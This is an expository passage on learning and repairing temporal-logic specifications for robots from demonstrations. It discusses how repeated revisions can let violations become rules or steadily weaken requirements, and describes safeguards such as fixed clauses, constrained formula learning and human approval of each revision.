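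The objection to revising rules to match demonstrations is that frequent violations can gradually become the rule. Suppose a hospital limits its robots to 1 metre per second, and the operators who record demonstrations always drive them 10 per cent above the limit. If the hospital raises the limit every year to match the recordings, it reaches 1.95 metres per second after seven years. Each revision fits the recordings, but nobody decided that the robots should go almost twice as fast.

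Whether revising the limit stops the violations depends on why the operators exceed it. If they drive at 1.1 metres per second because that speed suits the corridors, one revision is enough. If they always drive a little faster than the limit, the violations continue after every revision. The hospital cannot distinguish these cases using recordings from before the first revision, but it can check whether the operators speed up when the limit changes.

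The learning method also affects how easily violations become acceptable. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* allows a formula to misclassify some of the recordings, up to a set share. In the hospital, the sanitiser rule misclassifies two of the ten runs if all ten count as good examples, so a tolerance of 25 per cent would allow the rule and one of 10 per cent would exclude it. Even with the higher tolerance, a method biased towards short formulas would return something like F w, which fits all ten runs, because there are no examples of unacceptable behaviour to justify the longer formula with the sanitiser clause.

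Automatic repair has a similar bias. Georgescu and colleagues prove that each repair leaves every requirement either unchanged or weaker. A faulty methane sensor could therefore trigger a repair that weakens a requirement, and the requirement would stay weaker after someone replaced the sensor. Over many repairs, the requirements can only stay the same or get weaker unless a person restores them.

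#### Fixed clauses and human approval

One safeguard is to exclude certain clauses from revision. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) presents ATLAS, a tool that lets a user restrict the form of a learned formula. The user can require a certain pattern or proposition, or ask for a formula as similar as possible to an existing one.

In one example, a robot moves between regions A, B and R, where R is dangerous. From one good run and one bad run, a learner might conclude that the robot must start in A and then stay in B. This rule fits both runs, but the intended rule was that the robot must not get stuck in R. Constraining the formula's form can steer the learner towards the intended rule.

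Constraints on what a learned formula must contain have to be precise. Zhang and colleagues mention requiring the formula to contain R, but "eventually reach R" meets that requirement even if the designer wanted to prohibit R. Requiring the complete prohibition is not enough either, because if an "or" joins it to another clause, satisfying that clause satisfies the whole "or". To protect a clause, the designer can keep it outside the learned formula and join the two with "and", so that no revision of the learned part can cancel it. If the fixed clauses contradict each other, the program must stop and request a decision.

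Another safeguard is to have a person approve each revision. Georgescu and colleagues emphasise that their repairs are readable, but their program applies them without waiting for approval. Someone who cannot read temporal logic could judge an example instead. Roy and Huang's method, which finds a run on which two formulas disagree, could provide one by comparing the old rule with the proposed one. For the mine, the person would decide whether the pump may stay off when the water is high and methane is present.

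One example may not show everything that a revision would allow, so the program should keep querying the person about other differences. The person may also want a change that the program cannot generate. For instance, a mine manager might agree to leave the pump off only if the system also sounds an alarm. A procedure that only weakens existing requirements would never produce this new one.
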